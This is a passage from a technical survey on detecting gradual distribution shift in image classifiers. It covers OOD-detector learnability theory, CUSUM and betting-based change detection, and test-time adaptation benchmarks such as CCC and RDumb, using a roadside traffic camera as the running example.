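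Methods for estimating accuracy without labels show a similar limit. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some types of shift, including synthetic corruptions, but not on every complex real-world shift. A developer who tested such a method only on corruptions could therefore trust it too much in deployment.

### Evidence on detectors

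The correlation studies above measure how well models label images or pixels. None of them tests whether an OOD detector with a high AUROC on simulated shifts also has a high AUROC on real ones. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test doesn't show this either, because it averages results on corrupted images and unmodified photographs. The gap is substantial because developers often use simulated shifts to choose detectors.

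*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) comes closer. It made artificial anomalies with a diffusion model and with CutPaste, which copies a patch of an image to another place. It then ranked detectors on artificial and real anomalies and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it would be 1 for the five classifiers in fog.

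Ranking detectors on diffusion-generated anomalies worked well when one species of bird or flower was normal and all the others were anomalous. When the anomalies came only from the most similar class, the researchers report success for flowers but not for birds. Diffusion images were closer than CutPaste images to real anomalies from a different class, but CutPaste images were closer to local defects, so the simulation had to suit the kind of change, as it did with corruptions and natural shifts.

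Detectors may also respond to the simulation itself, which matters less for classifiers. Yang and colleagues concluded in the ImageNet-OOD study that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Traces left by an image generator are a form of covariate shift, so they could raise a detector's scores even when the simulated change is mild.

Generated images can also change the ranking of detectors if they affect some differently from others. In IS-OOD, most detectors did better on generated images, but GradNorm did much worse. Long and colleagues found that GradNorm tends to flag images for which the classifier gives all classes similar probabilities.

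Simulated and real shifts can rank detectors differently even when the simulation is good. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven anomaly detectors on 690 datasets and found that the ranking depended heavily on which datasets they chose. They recommend using at least 200 datasets. A fair test of simulated shifts would therefore also measure how well one real dataset predicts the ranking on another, because a simulation can hardly be expected to predict rankings better than real data does.

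Even if simulated shifts rank detectors in the same order as real ones, that is not enough to set a detector's threshold. Suppose the roadside camera's detector flags scores of 0.30 or more. Vans in real fog score about 0.25, but traces left by the generator raise the scores of simulated foggy vans to about 0.35. The detector would flag most of the simulated vans and miss most of the real ones. If every other detector had the same problem, their order could stay the same even though the authority had chosen a threshold that fails on the road.

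## What statistical theory says about detecting slow change

Most of the tests described so far judge each input by itself. Researchers have proved limits on how well any detector can do this. A monitor that combines many inputs can detect much smaller shifts, but it needs time to collect the inputs.

### The limit on judging single inputs

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a detector can learn to flag OOD inputs if it trains only on ID data. They extended this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which also covers AUROC. They consider a set of possible situations, each with one ID distribution and one OOD distribution. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of ID examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

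If the set contains every possible situation, the task is not learnable for any detector that can do more than accept everything or flag everything. One reason is that ID and OOD inputs may overlap. For example, a grey shape in the fog could be an ordinary van or a new kind of vehicle. The detector should accept it if new vehicles are rare and flag it if they are common, but ID training images don't show how common they will be. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, but the best ranking against one OOD distribution may not be the best against another.

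Fang and colleagues proved that the task can be unlearnable even without the overlap for detectors of limited flexibility, which include ordinary neural networks. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) dropped the limit on flexibility and let the number of examples needed differ between distributions. The task remained unlearnable, which disproved a conjecture in the 2022 paper. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and a new image in a gap could be a rare ID vehicle or an OOD one, since both explanations fit the training data equally well.

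Several extra assumptions make the task learnable:

- **Few possible ID distributions.** If the possible inputs are bounded and there are finitely many ID distributions, Fang and colleagues show that the task is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single rule is almost optimal both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
- **A minimum distance.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is enough for all OOD inputs to lie more than some known distance τ from all ID inputs.
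- **Smooth densities.** If ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, it is also enough for the probability density of either group to change smoothly, within known limits.

If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input, the detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. But developers can't know in advance how many examples they need unless they know a limit on how widely the ID data can spread.

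Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. When appearance changes slowly, the new images are at first closer to the original data than the minimum distance. For example, the first images taken through a slightly dirty lens lie very close to the clean ones, so the rule accepts them.

### What a sequence adds

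Suppose the roadside detector's scores on summer images follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A little dirt on the lens changes this to N(0.1,1). The AUROC for telling a dirty-lens image from a clean one is

Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. This is barely better than guessing. But the mean score of 1,000 images has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so a shift of 0.1 is about 3.2 standard errors. With a clean lens, a mean that high would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

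In practice, the authority doesn't know when the dirt began to build up, so it doesn't know which 1,000 images to average. It could test again after every new image, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated sequences of 100 values from an unchanging normal distribution and tested the mean after each value from the 20th on. Each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, but about 23% of the sequences produced at least one false alarm. If the 81 tests had been independent, the figure would have been 98.4%.

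### CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles both the unknown starting time and the repeated tests. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the method for a known distribution f₀ before the change and f₁ after it. Each score x contributes the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is positive if x fits the changed distribution better. For a change from N(0,1) to N(δ,1), the contribution is

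ℓ(x) = δx − δ²/2.

It averages −δ²/2 before the change and +δ²/2 after it. CUSUM adds up these contributions but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

The alarm sounds when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. Resetting Wₙ to zero discards old evidence against a change, so a long period without change doesn't delay the response to a later shift.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of inputs before an alarm if nothing ever changes. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains that setting b = log γ (a natural logarithm) keeps the average run length at γ or more. For an average run length of at least a million inputs, b is log(10⁶), or about 13.8.

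Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The table shows both effects for a CUSUM that is looking for a step of 0.2. The last two columns use a standard approximation for normally distributed scores:

| Threshold b | Guaranteed run length | Estimated run length | Average delay after a step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 300 | 67 |
| 5 | 148 | 9,100 | 210 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.4 million | 460 |
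| 13.8 | 1 million | 63 million | 650 |

The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold b, while the run length before a false alarm grows exponentially with b. Raising b can therefore greatly reduce false alarms while adding fairly little delay. The guaranteed figures are also very conservative, so an operator can respond sooner by tuning the threshold on a long record of normal scores.

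The detection delay in a single run can be far from the average. Xie and colleagues show a run in which the mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 inputs. With b = 2, the alarm comes 60 inputs after the change, much sooner than the average delay of about 250 inputs given by the same approximation. With b = 1, there is a false alarm at input 112.

CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its false-alarm rate if the scores are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. No procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible starting time. A camera's scores are unlikely to be independent, because vehicles that pass during the same rain shower have similar scores. Treating those scores as independent makes false alarms more common than the table shows.

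The choice of δ matters for slow change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives a common version of CUSUM that subtracts an allowance k from each score's deviation from the normal mean:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ₀ − k).

A second sum detects downward shifts. The usual allowance is half a standard deviation, which corresponds to δ = 1, and the usual threshold is four standard deviations. With these settings, the pair of sums raises a false alarm about every 170 inputs on average. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations only shortens the average wait for an alarm to about 140 inputs, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a shift that small.

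### Steps and ramps

The average contribution δ²/2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures the average evidence of the change from each input. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to shifts that keep changing after they begin. If the shift's profile over time is known in advance, the best possible delay is, to a first approximation, the number of inputs at which the summed divergences reach the log-threshold.

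Suppose the threshold is log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8. A sudden step of 0.2 adds 0.2²/2 = 0.02 per input, so the delay n satisfies

0.02n = 13.8, which gives n ≈ 690.

Now suppose the mean rises by 0.0001 per input. The i-th input has a shift of 0.0001i, and the sum of i² up to n is about n³/3. The delay therefore satisfies

Σ (0.0001i)²/2 ≈ 0.0001² × n³/6 = 13.8, which gives n ≈ 2,020.

By then the ramp has also reached a shift of about 0.2. It takes about three times as long as the step because its first 1,000 inputs supply only about 12% of the evidence.

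A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the shift is smaller when the alarm comes. If the mean rises ten times more slowly, the delay grows to about 9,400 inputs, and the shift by then is only 0.09. Slowness alone therefore doesn't make a shift undetectable, as long as the monitor keeps comparing new inputs with the original data. A shift that fades is harder to detect. Liang and colleagues note that detection performs very poorly if the evidence per input falls in proportion to 1/n, because the total evidence then grows only as fast as log n.

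These delays apply to a monitor that is given the ramp's slope but not its starting time. Each possible start implies a different shift for the current input. The simple recursion no longer works, because a new score can make an earlier start more likely than the one that previously looked best. Liang and colleagues therefore compare all the starting times within a recent window. If the slope is unknown too, the monitor also searches over slopes.

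An ordinary CUSUM can still do reasonably well. If it is tuned to a step of 0.2, each input's average contribution to the statistic on this ramp is negative until the shift passes 0.1, at input 1,000. Detection then takes roughly another 1,200 inputs, or about 2,200 in total instead of 2,020. If the CUSUM is tuned to a step of 1, the average contribution stays negative until input 5,000.

### Moving reference windows

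Both calculations compare new inputs with the original data. Many monitors instead compare them with recent data, to avoid repeated alarms about a change the operator already knows about. Using recent data as the baseline can completely hide a gradual shift.

Suppose a monitor compares current scores with scores from 1,000 inputs earlier, and the mean rises by 0.0001 per input. Once the older scores also come from the ramp, the expected difference is always

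0.0001n − 0.0001(n − 1,000) = 0.1.

The table compares this difference with the total shift. The last column gives the AUROC for telling current inputs from the original ones:

| Inputs since the ramp began | Total shift | Difference from 1,000 inputs earlier | AUROC against original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 30,000 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

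If each side of the comparison is an average of 200 scores, the difference has a standard error of 0.1. The expected difference is then one standard error above zero, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six if nothing had changed. A monitor that tests each comparison separately, with a threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms, will probably miss the ramp for a long time. By input 10,000, a comparison of 200 current scores with a large sample of the original data would show a difference of about 14 standard errors.

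A moving reference measures how fast the data are changing, but measuring the total change requires a fixed one. A longer gap between the reference and the current data makes a slow change easier to see, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) similarly notes that the right window length depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For the roadside camera, a comparison with the same week last year would remove most of the seasonal effect. But it would show only one year's wear on the lens, however old the lens was. The authority therefore needs a fixed reference as well, ideally one that covers every season.

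### Testing by betting

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one even if nothing changes. A sequential test by betting can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the monitor's wealth does not grow on average.

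A process with this property is called a martingale. By Ville's inequality, if the wealth never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check and whenever they decide to stop.

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use a simple bet. They convert each new value into u, the share of values in the original data that lie below it. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The wealth after input j is

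Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ × (1 + εⱼ(uⱼ − 0.5)),

where εⱼ lies between −2 and 2. The monitor must choose εⱼ before it sees uⱼ. With ε = 1, a value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a value of 0.2 then multiplies it by 0.7, which leaves 0.98.

For the shift from N(0,1) to N(0.1,1), the best constant bet is about ε = 0.34. Log wealth then grows by about 0.0048 per input, close to the 0.005 that CUSUM gains when both distributions are known. If the shift is present from the start, wealth reaches 20 after about 630 inputs.

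This test is slow to detect a late shift. If it makes the same bet for 10,000 inputs before anything changes, it loses so much money that it needs more than 10,000 shifted inputs to recover and raise an alarm. Betting less while nothing seems to be changing reduces the loss. Gary Lorden's 1971 solution is to start a new test at every input and raise the alarm when any of them succeeds. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) generalises this method. CUSUM also works like a series of restarted tests. Restarting gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and instead guarantees an average run length, which is the average number of inputs before a false alarm. Research continues on detectors that combine betting tests with different starting times, for example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026).

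Bar and colleagues use their test to control test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model updates itself on unlabelled inputs. Many such methods adjust the model to lower its entropy, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are. But a model can lower its entropy by giving every input the same label. This happened in a toy example with two classes, even when the data hadn't shifted.

Their method, POEM, uses a betting test to check whether the model's entropies still follow their original distribution, and uses the result to adjust the model until they do. In the toy example, POEM left the classifier almost unchanged when there was no shift. They report higher accuracy under shift on standard test sets, including the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, and no loss of accuracy without shift.

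The wealth in POEM doesn't measure how far the images have shifted. If the model adapts well, its entropies return to normal and the wealth stops growing, even while the lens gets dirtier. The bet detects only changes in the average of u, so it can miss a shift that makes some predictions more certain and others less. Normal entropies don't guarantee correct labels either, because a model can be confident in a wrong one.

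### Any change and harmful change

A monitor that looks for any change will find one if it has enough data. A shift of 0.01 provides 0.00005 units of evidence per input, so the evidence reaches the threshold of 13.8 after about 276,000 inputs. A camera that sees 10,000 vehicles a day would raise this alarm in about four weeks, although a shift this small might not cause any extra errors. One remedy is to set CUSUM's allowance at the largest shift the operator will tolerate. The large default allowance, which is a weakness for early warning, is then useful because it prevents alarms about trivial changes. To choose the allowance, the operator must know how much shift the classifier can handle.

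Ackerman and colleagues instead monitor the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. They note that this will probably miss changes in the data that don't affect the model's performance, which is an advantage if the operator cares only about harmful changes. They simulate change by leaving one handwritten digit out of the training data and adding it to the stream later. Their detector compares the scores before and after every possible starting time for the change, and limits false alarms with a threshold that rises as the stream gets longer.

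Confidence is only a proxy for accuracy. Fog might lower the classifier's confidence while every label stays correct, which would trigger an alarm over a harmless shift. Monitoring confidence also can't detect concept shift, such as the rule change for pick-up trucks. Jaziri and colleagues proved that different shifts can produce identical scores, so a monitor that uses only the scores can't distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one when their scores match.

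Labels make it possible to test for harm directly, but they are slow to collect. Suppose the classifier's error rate suddenly rises from 5% to 8%. One labelled image provides on average

0.08 log(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 log(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081

units of evidence. With a guaranteed run length of 10,000 labelled images, the threshold is log(10⁴) ≈ 9.2, so CUSUM needs about 1,140 labelled images. At 20 a day, that takes 57 days. A monitor without labels could respond much sooner, and the authority could use its alarms to decide when to label more images.

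### What a test of gradual shift must report

AUROC on pooled data can't replace these measurements, because it ignores the order of the inputs. The table shows three streams of 2,000 inputs. In each, the average shift is 0.1 and the pooled AUROC against the original data is about 0.53. The last column gives the first-order delay for a threshold of 13.8, with the profile known:

| Stream | Pooled AUROC | Delay |
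|---|---|---|
| A constant shift of 0.1 | 0.53 | 2,760, so usually no alarm before the stream ends |
| A ramp from 0 to 0.2 | 0.53 | about 2,000 |
| A shift of 0.2 for 1,000 inputs, then none | 0.53 | 690 |

AUROC also leaves out the threshold, the reference data and the way the monitor combines scores. A useful test of gradual shift has to report all three, along with the schedule of the shift and these results:

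- **False alarms on an unshifted stream,** at the same threshold as the delays. The stream must be long. If a monitor runs for 10,000 independent inputs without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. Ackerman and colleagues suspect that many published tests use streams that are too short.
- **The distribution of detection delays over many runs,** and the share of runs with no alarm. An average over successful runs alone makes a monitor look faster if it misses the difficult cases.
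- **The severity of the shift at the alarm.** A delay of 9,400 inputs may be acceptable on a ramp that has reached only 0.09 by then, but not after a large step.
- **The classifier's accuracy over time,** with the number of errors it makes before the alarm. These show whether the alarm came before the harm and whether there was any harm to prevent.

Even with these figures, two monitors can be hard to rank. Ackerman and colleagues ask whether a false-alarm probability of 0.05 with a delay of 7 batches is better than 0.03 with a delay of 10. They propose a loss function that combines the errors and the delay into one number, but its weights have to reflect how serious each is for the operator. For the roadside camera, a false alarm might waste an hour of a technician's time, while a late alarm might leave thousands of vehicles miscounted.

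## Simulated streams that change over time

Building a stream requires images, a way of shifting them and a schedule that sets their order. Most published streams come from research on test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself as it processes test images. Updates from one batch carry over to the next, so the model's accuracy can depend on the order of the images.

### From jumps to steps

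The crudest common stream is Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C), which joins the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C end to end, all at severity 5. Each corruption has 50,000 images, making 750,000 in total. For the roadside camera, this would be like a week of the thickest fog followed by a week of the worst blur, with no clear day in between.

Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, compared this kind of stream with a gentler one. Within each corruption, the severity climbs from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next corruption begins. The table shows error rates on ImageNet-C images at severity 5 in both streams:

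| Method | All at severity 5 | Rising and falling severity |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Batch statistics only | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| AdaContrast | 65.5% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 62.7% | 43.1% |
| Robust mean teacher | 59.8% | 41.5% |

The second method uses only the current batch to recalculate the averages that the network uses to rescale its features. It keeps nothing from earlier batches, so the schedule doesn't affect it. Tent also adjusts a small set of weights to make the model more confident. AdaContrast trains the model to give similar features to differently altered copies of an image. CoTTA and the robust mean teacher train the model on the predictions of a "teacher", a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights.

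The two teacher methods gained about 18 to 20 percentage points from the gentler schedule. By the time severe fog arrives, the model has already adjusted to mild fog, so its own predictions are a better guide for further learning. But it has also seen more foggy images by then, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra images from the effect of the gradual change.

Gradual change doesn't help every method. AdaContrast got worse on ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error at severity 5 rose from 60.9% to 75.9%. The gradual stream has nine stages per corruption instead of one, which probably gives Tent's mistakes more time to build up.

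### Continuously Changing Corruptions

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a longer and smoother stream called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two corruptions, and one fades out while the other grows. They made it as follows:

1. Divide the ImageNet-C severity scale into steps of 0.25 from 0 to 5, which gives 21 levels per corruption.
2. Apply every pair of corruptions, in either order and at every combination of levels, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Measure how many an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The 210 ordered pairs and 441 combinations required about 463 million altered images.
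3. Choose a target accuracy for this fixed network: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium or 2% for CCC-Hard.
4. Find a path from the first corruption alone to the second alone. Each step either lowers the first severity by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25, and the path keeps accuracy as close to the target as possible.
5. At each step, draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs, depending on the chosen speed, then crop, flip and corrupt them.
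6. At the end of the path, pick a new corruption and repeat until the stream has 7.5 million images.

CCC has 27 streams, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three orderings of the corruptions. A path in CCC-Medium has 34 steps on average, so one corruption replaces another over about 34,000 images at the fastest speed and 170,000 at the slowest. If the roadside camera photographs 10,000 vehicles a day, each replacement takes between 3 and 17 days, and the whole stream lasts about two years. The photographs repeat, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 of them. Each appears about 150 times in a stream, with different crops and corruptions.

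In CIN-C, a model's accuracy jumps up and down because some corruptions are much harder than others. CCC keeps a fixed network's accuracy nearly constant, so a long decline in an adapting model's accuracy is easier to attribute to the adaptation. This control is only approximate because the path-finding algorithm matches the average accuracy over a path, and individual steps can be easier or harder.

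Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation. These are the average accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Method | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
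| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA works like Tent but skips images that have very uncertain predictions or resemble earlier ones. It had the second-best result on CIN-C, at 43.8%, but fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. Testing only on the short CIN-C stream would not have revealed this failure.

The collapse is more likely due to the stream's length than to its smooth change. At the middle speed, CCC-Medium is roughly as difficult as CIN-C and changes about as fast, but it is ten times as long. Smooth change is the less likely cause because Döbler and colleagues found that some methods do much better when severity changes in steps.

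Press and colleagues reproduced the failure in a toy problem with two classes. Lowering entropy first made the model rely more on the feature that separates the classes, and accuracy rose. If the shift had also added enough noise in another direction, the model could then become even more confident by relying on that noise, and accuracy fell. The model's weights grew during this process, but in a real network the growth became visible only after the collapse, so monitoring weight size would reveal the problem too late.

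Tent did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even after processing 100 million of them. Small datasets are therefore a weak test of long-term stability.

### When to reset the model

RDumb runs ETA but restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after only about 12,500 images, so it loses little by starting again. RDumb's accuracy averaged 37.9% over the four streams in the table and one other. EATA, which adds a penalty to ETA that keeps the weights near their original values, averaged 35.5%.

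With some other networks, EATA was slightly more accurate than periodic resetting. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer's accuracy was 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb, which counts as a collapse by Press and colleagues' own definition.

A fixed interval also ignores the state of the model. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model only when its predictions bunch up in a few classes. They average the raw outputs over a batch, apply softmax to get a probability p for each class, and compute the concentration

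C = Σ p log p.

With 1,000 classes, C is about −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. When C rises above its running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, while the earlier layers keep what they have learned. The further C rises above the average, the more layers the method restores.

Lim and colleagues added each kind of reset separately to ROID, a method that repeatedly mixes the original weights back into the model. On CCC-Hard, accuracy was 12.5% with no extra resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with their adaptive resets. They report a 44% improvement from periodic to adaptive resets, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain is 6.8 percentage points. On the easier streams, the gains were 2 to 3 points.

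They also tested a version of CCC in which each corruption lasts for a random length of time. On one ordering of CCC-Hard, ROID scored 16.5% alone, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with adaptive resets. Periodic resets had helped on the regular version of the same stream, so testing on a regular schedule can overstate how well they would work on a road.

A full reset also discards what the model learned from earlier shifts, which could help when those shifts recur. When Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, accuracy with periodic resets was 35.6% on the first round and 35.8% on the last. With adaptive resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0% because the model kept some of what it had learned. The same approach would help with a camera that operates in fog every winter.

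Their results also cast doubt on the 1.1% average that Press and colleagues originally reported for ETA on CCC-Medium. In their re-run, ETA averaged 19.0%, slightly above the unadapted model's 16.9%, with wide variation between streams. ETA still fell below 1% on CCC-Hard in both studies. The collapse on long streams is therefore well supported, but how soon it happens may depend on implementation details.

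### Why these streams do not test detection

All of these experiments measure adaptation, scored as the share of images that the model labels correctly. Nobody records whether an alarm sounded or how long it took. Lim and colleagues use a trigger that resembles an alarm, but its purpose is to protect the model. In one experiment, they lowered the trigger's threshold so that it reset models that were adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. A false alarm of this kind does no harm, while one at the highway authority takes up a technician's time.

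CCC would also need changes before it could test a detector. It has no stretch of clean images, so researchers can't count false alarms or measure detection delay from the start of the shift. The kind of corruption changes gradually, but the difficulty, measured by the fixed network's accuracy, is nearly constant by design. Even CCC-Easy starts at 34% accuracy, far below the level at which an operator would want a warning. Researchers could use the accuracy measurements from step 2 to design a path that starts with clean images and slowly gets harder.

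The streams contain no unknown classes either. This matters because methods such as Tent make a model more confident on whatever inputs it receives. If cargo bikes were in the stream, the model could become more confident that they are motorcycles, and a detector that relies on low confidence would then miss them.

### Detectors on shifting data

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, brought detection and gradual change together. They call a shift continuous if the distance between the distributions at neighbouring times stays below a small value ε:

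d(Dₜ, Dₜ₊₁) < ε.

The condition applies to both ID and OOD inputs. Small steps can still add up to a large shift. The detector must keep up as the appearance of known classes changes and continue to flag new classes.

Meta OOD learning (MOL) simulates adaptation during training to learn features that need only a few updates when the data change. It also generates artificial outliers near the edge of each class to train the detector. After deployment, it updates only the last parts of the network.

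One test uses rotated handwritten digits. The method trains on labelled upright digits and unlabelled digits rotated by up to 60°. In the test stream, the rotation increases from 120° to 174° in steps of 6°, and the method gets 100 digits for adaptation at each step. The OOD inputs are rotated letters and rotated greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

The other main test uses CIFAR-10 images with severity rising from 1 to 5 and falling back within each corruption. The method practises on seven corruptions and is tested on seven others. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet images with the same corruptions are the OOD inputs. The table gives the average AUROC over the two OOD datasets in each test, with accuracy on the known classes:

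| Method | AUROC, rotated digits | Accuracy | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no adaptation | 0.835 | 25.6% | 0.565 | 38.5% |
| Softmax score, simple adaptation | 0.826 | 28.3% | 0.631 | 56.2% |
| Energy score, no adaptation | 0.951 | 25.6% | 0.571 | 38.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, no adaptation | 0.935 | 24.9% | 0.559 | 44.2% |
| MOL | 0.977 | 35.6% | 0.706 | 64.1% |

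Without adaptation, the detectors performed close to chance on corrupted CIFAR-10. MOL did better, but it still accepted 86% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In the digit test, MOL separated digits from other pictures almost perfectly, yet it mislabelled nearly two thirds of the digits. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a 6 rotated by 174° looks like a 9.

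The shift is also less continuous than the definition suggests. The first rotation in the test differs by 60° from the last one used in training. In the CIFAR-10 test, Wu and colleagues sampled only ten points from a sequence of seven corruptions with nine stages each. If those points are spread evenly, most neighbouring pairs belong to different corruptions.

The data used for adaptation is a more serious problem for deployment. At each step, MOL receives a small sample of unlabeled images, all from known classes, because everything novel has already been removed. To get such a sample, the roadside camera would have to separate cargo bikes from vans, which is the detector's job, before the detector could be updated.

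### "Temporal drift" as a change of dataset

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does not need a clean sample. Its detector keeps a dictionary of the strangest images it has seen during use, and adds a new image if it looks stranger than the least strange one in the dictionary. The final score combines distance from the training images with closeness to the dictionary images, and either one makes an image look more OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, OODD reached an AUROC of 0.936 on far-OOD datasets, compared with 0.824 for the nearest-neighbour score.

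In their test of "temporal drift", the OOD images come from one complete dataset, then another, then a third. These are Textures, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and the house numbers of SVHN. The table gives the AUROC on each dataset for three orders:

| Order | Textures | Places365 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Textures, Places365, SVHN | 0.918 | 0.833 | 0.971 |
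| Places365, SVHN, Textures | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.973 |
| SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 0.878 | 0.802 | 0.987 |

The dictionary helped in every case, and it helped each dataset most when that dataset came first. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works. The effect of order also suggests a weakness, because out-of-distribution images from the first dataset may stay in the dictionary and leave less room for later ones. For Places365, most of the benefit disappeared when that dataset came third.

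The drift in this test consists of two sudden jumps, and the CIFAR-100 images stay the same throughout. If the appearance of the known classes changed, the dictionary could make detection worse. It might store a few vans seen through a dirty lens as novelties, and every later van seen through that lens would then look more novel.

*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the contamination and the ageing of stored examples. It builds on NegLabel, the CLIP-based method that adds text labels for things outside the known classes. For each suspicious test image, the detector learns a new label of this kind, with a penalty that keeps the label away from the typical images of every known class. A bank of limited size holds the learned labels. When the bank is full, a buffer stores displaced labels, which is meant to help the detector follow new kinds of OOD input without losing useful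 older labels.

On the Four-OOD benchmark, with ImageNet as the ID data, TINS accepted 6.7% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 14.0% for the previous best method. This shows that learning during use can improve detection, but the result is an average over held-out datasets and doesn't measure detection delay. The evaluation also includes a "Temporal-shift" setting. The stated reason for the buffer is that OOD data may change drastically, which fits a switch between datasets better than gradual change, such as a lens getting slightly dirtier each day.

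### When the known classes grow

The boundary between ID and OOD can also move when developers teach the model new classes. Cargo bikes are OOD until the classifier learns a sixth label for them, and ID afterwards. A detector that still flags them after the update is wrong, even though the bikes look the same.

A benchmark from December 2025 tests more than 450 combinations of continual-learning methods and OOD detectors. Continual learning means training a model on new classes in stages while trying to preserve its accuracy on the old ones. Testing the methods and detectors together makes sense because each update changes the features the detector relies on. If training on cargo bikes makes the network worse at recognizing buses, the detector may start flagging ordinary buses as novel.

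The set of known classes also changes over time, but it grows in steps that the developers choose, and they know when each step happens. An operator can therefore choose a new threshold after every update. When light fades or a lens gets dirty, the operator isn't told when the change has become large enough to matter.

### A rising share of new inputs

Ackerman and colleagues came closer to testing detection under gradual change. In their simulations, they gradually increased the share of an unseen digit in the stream and measured detection delay and false alarms.

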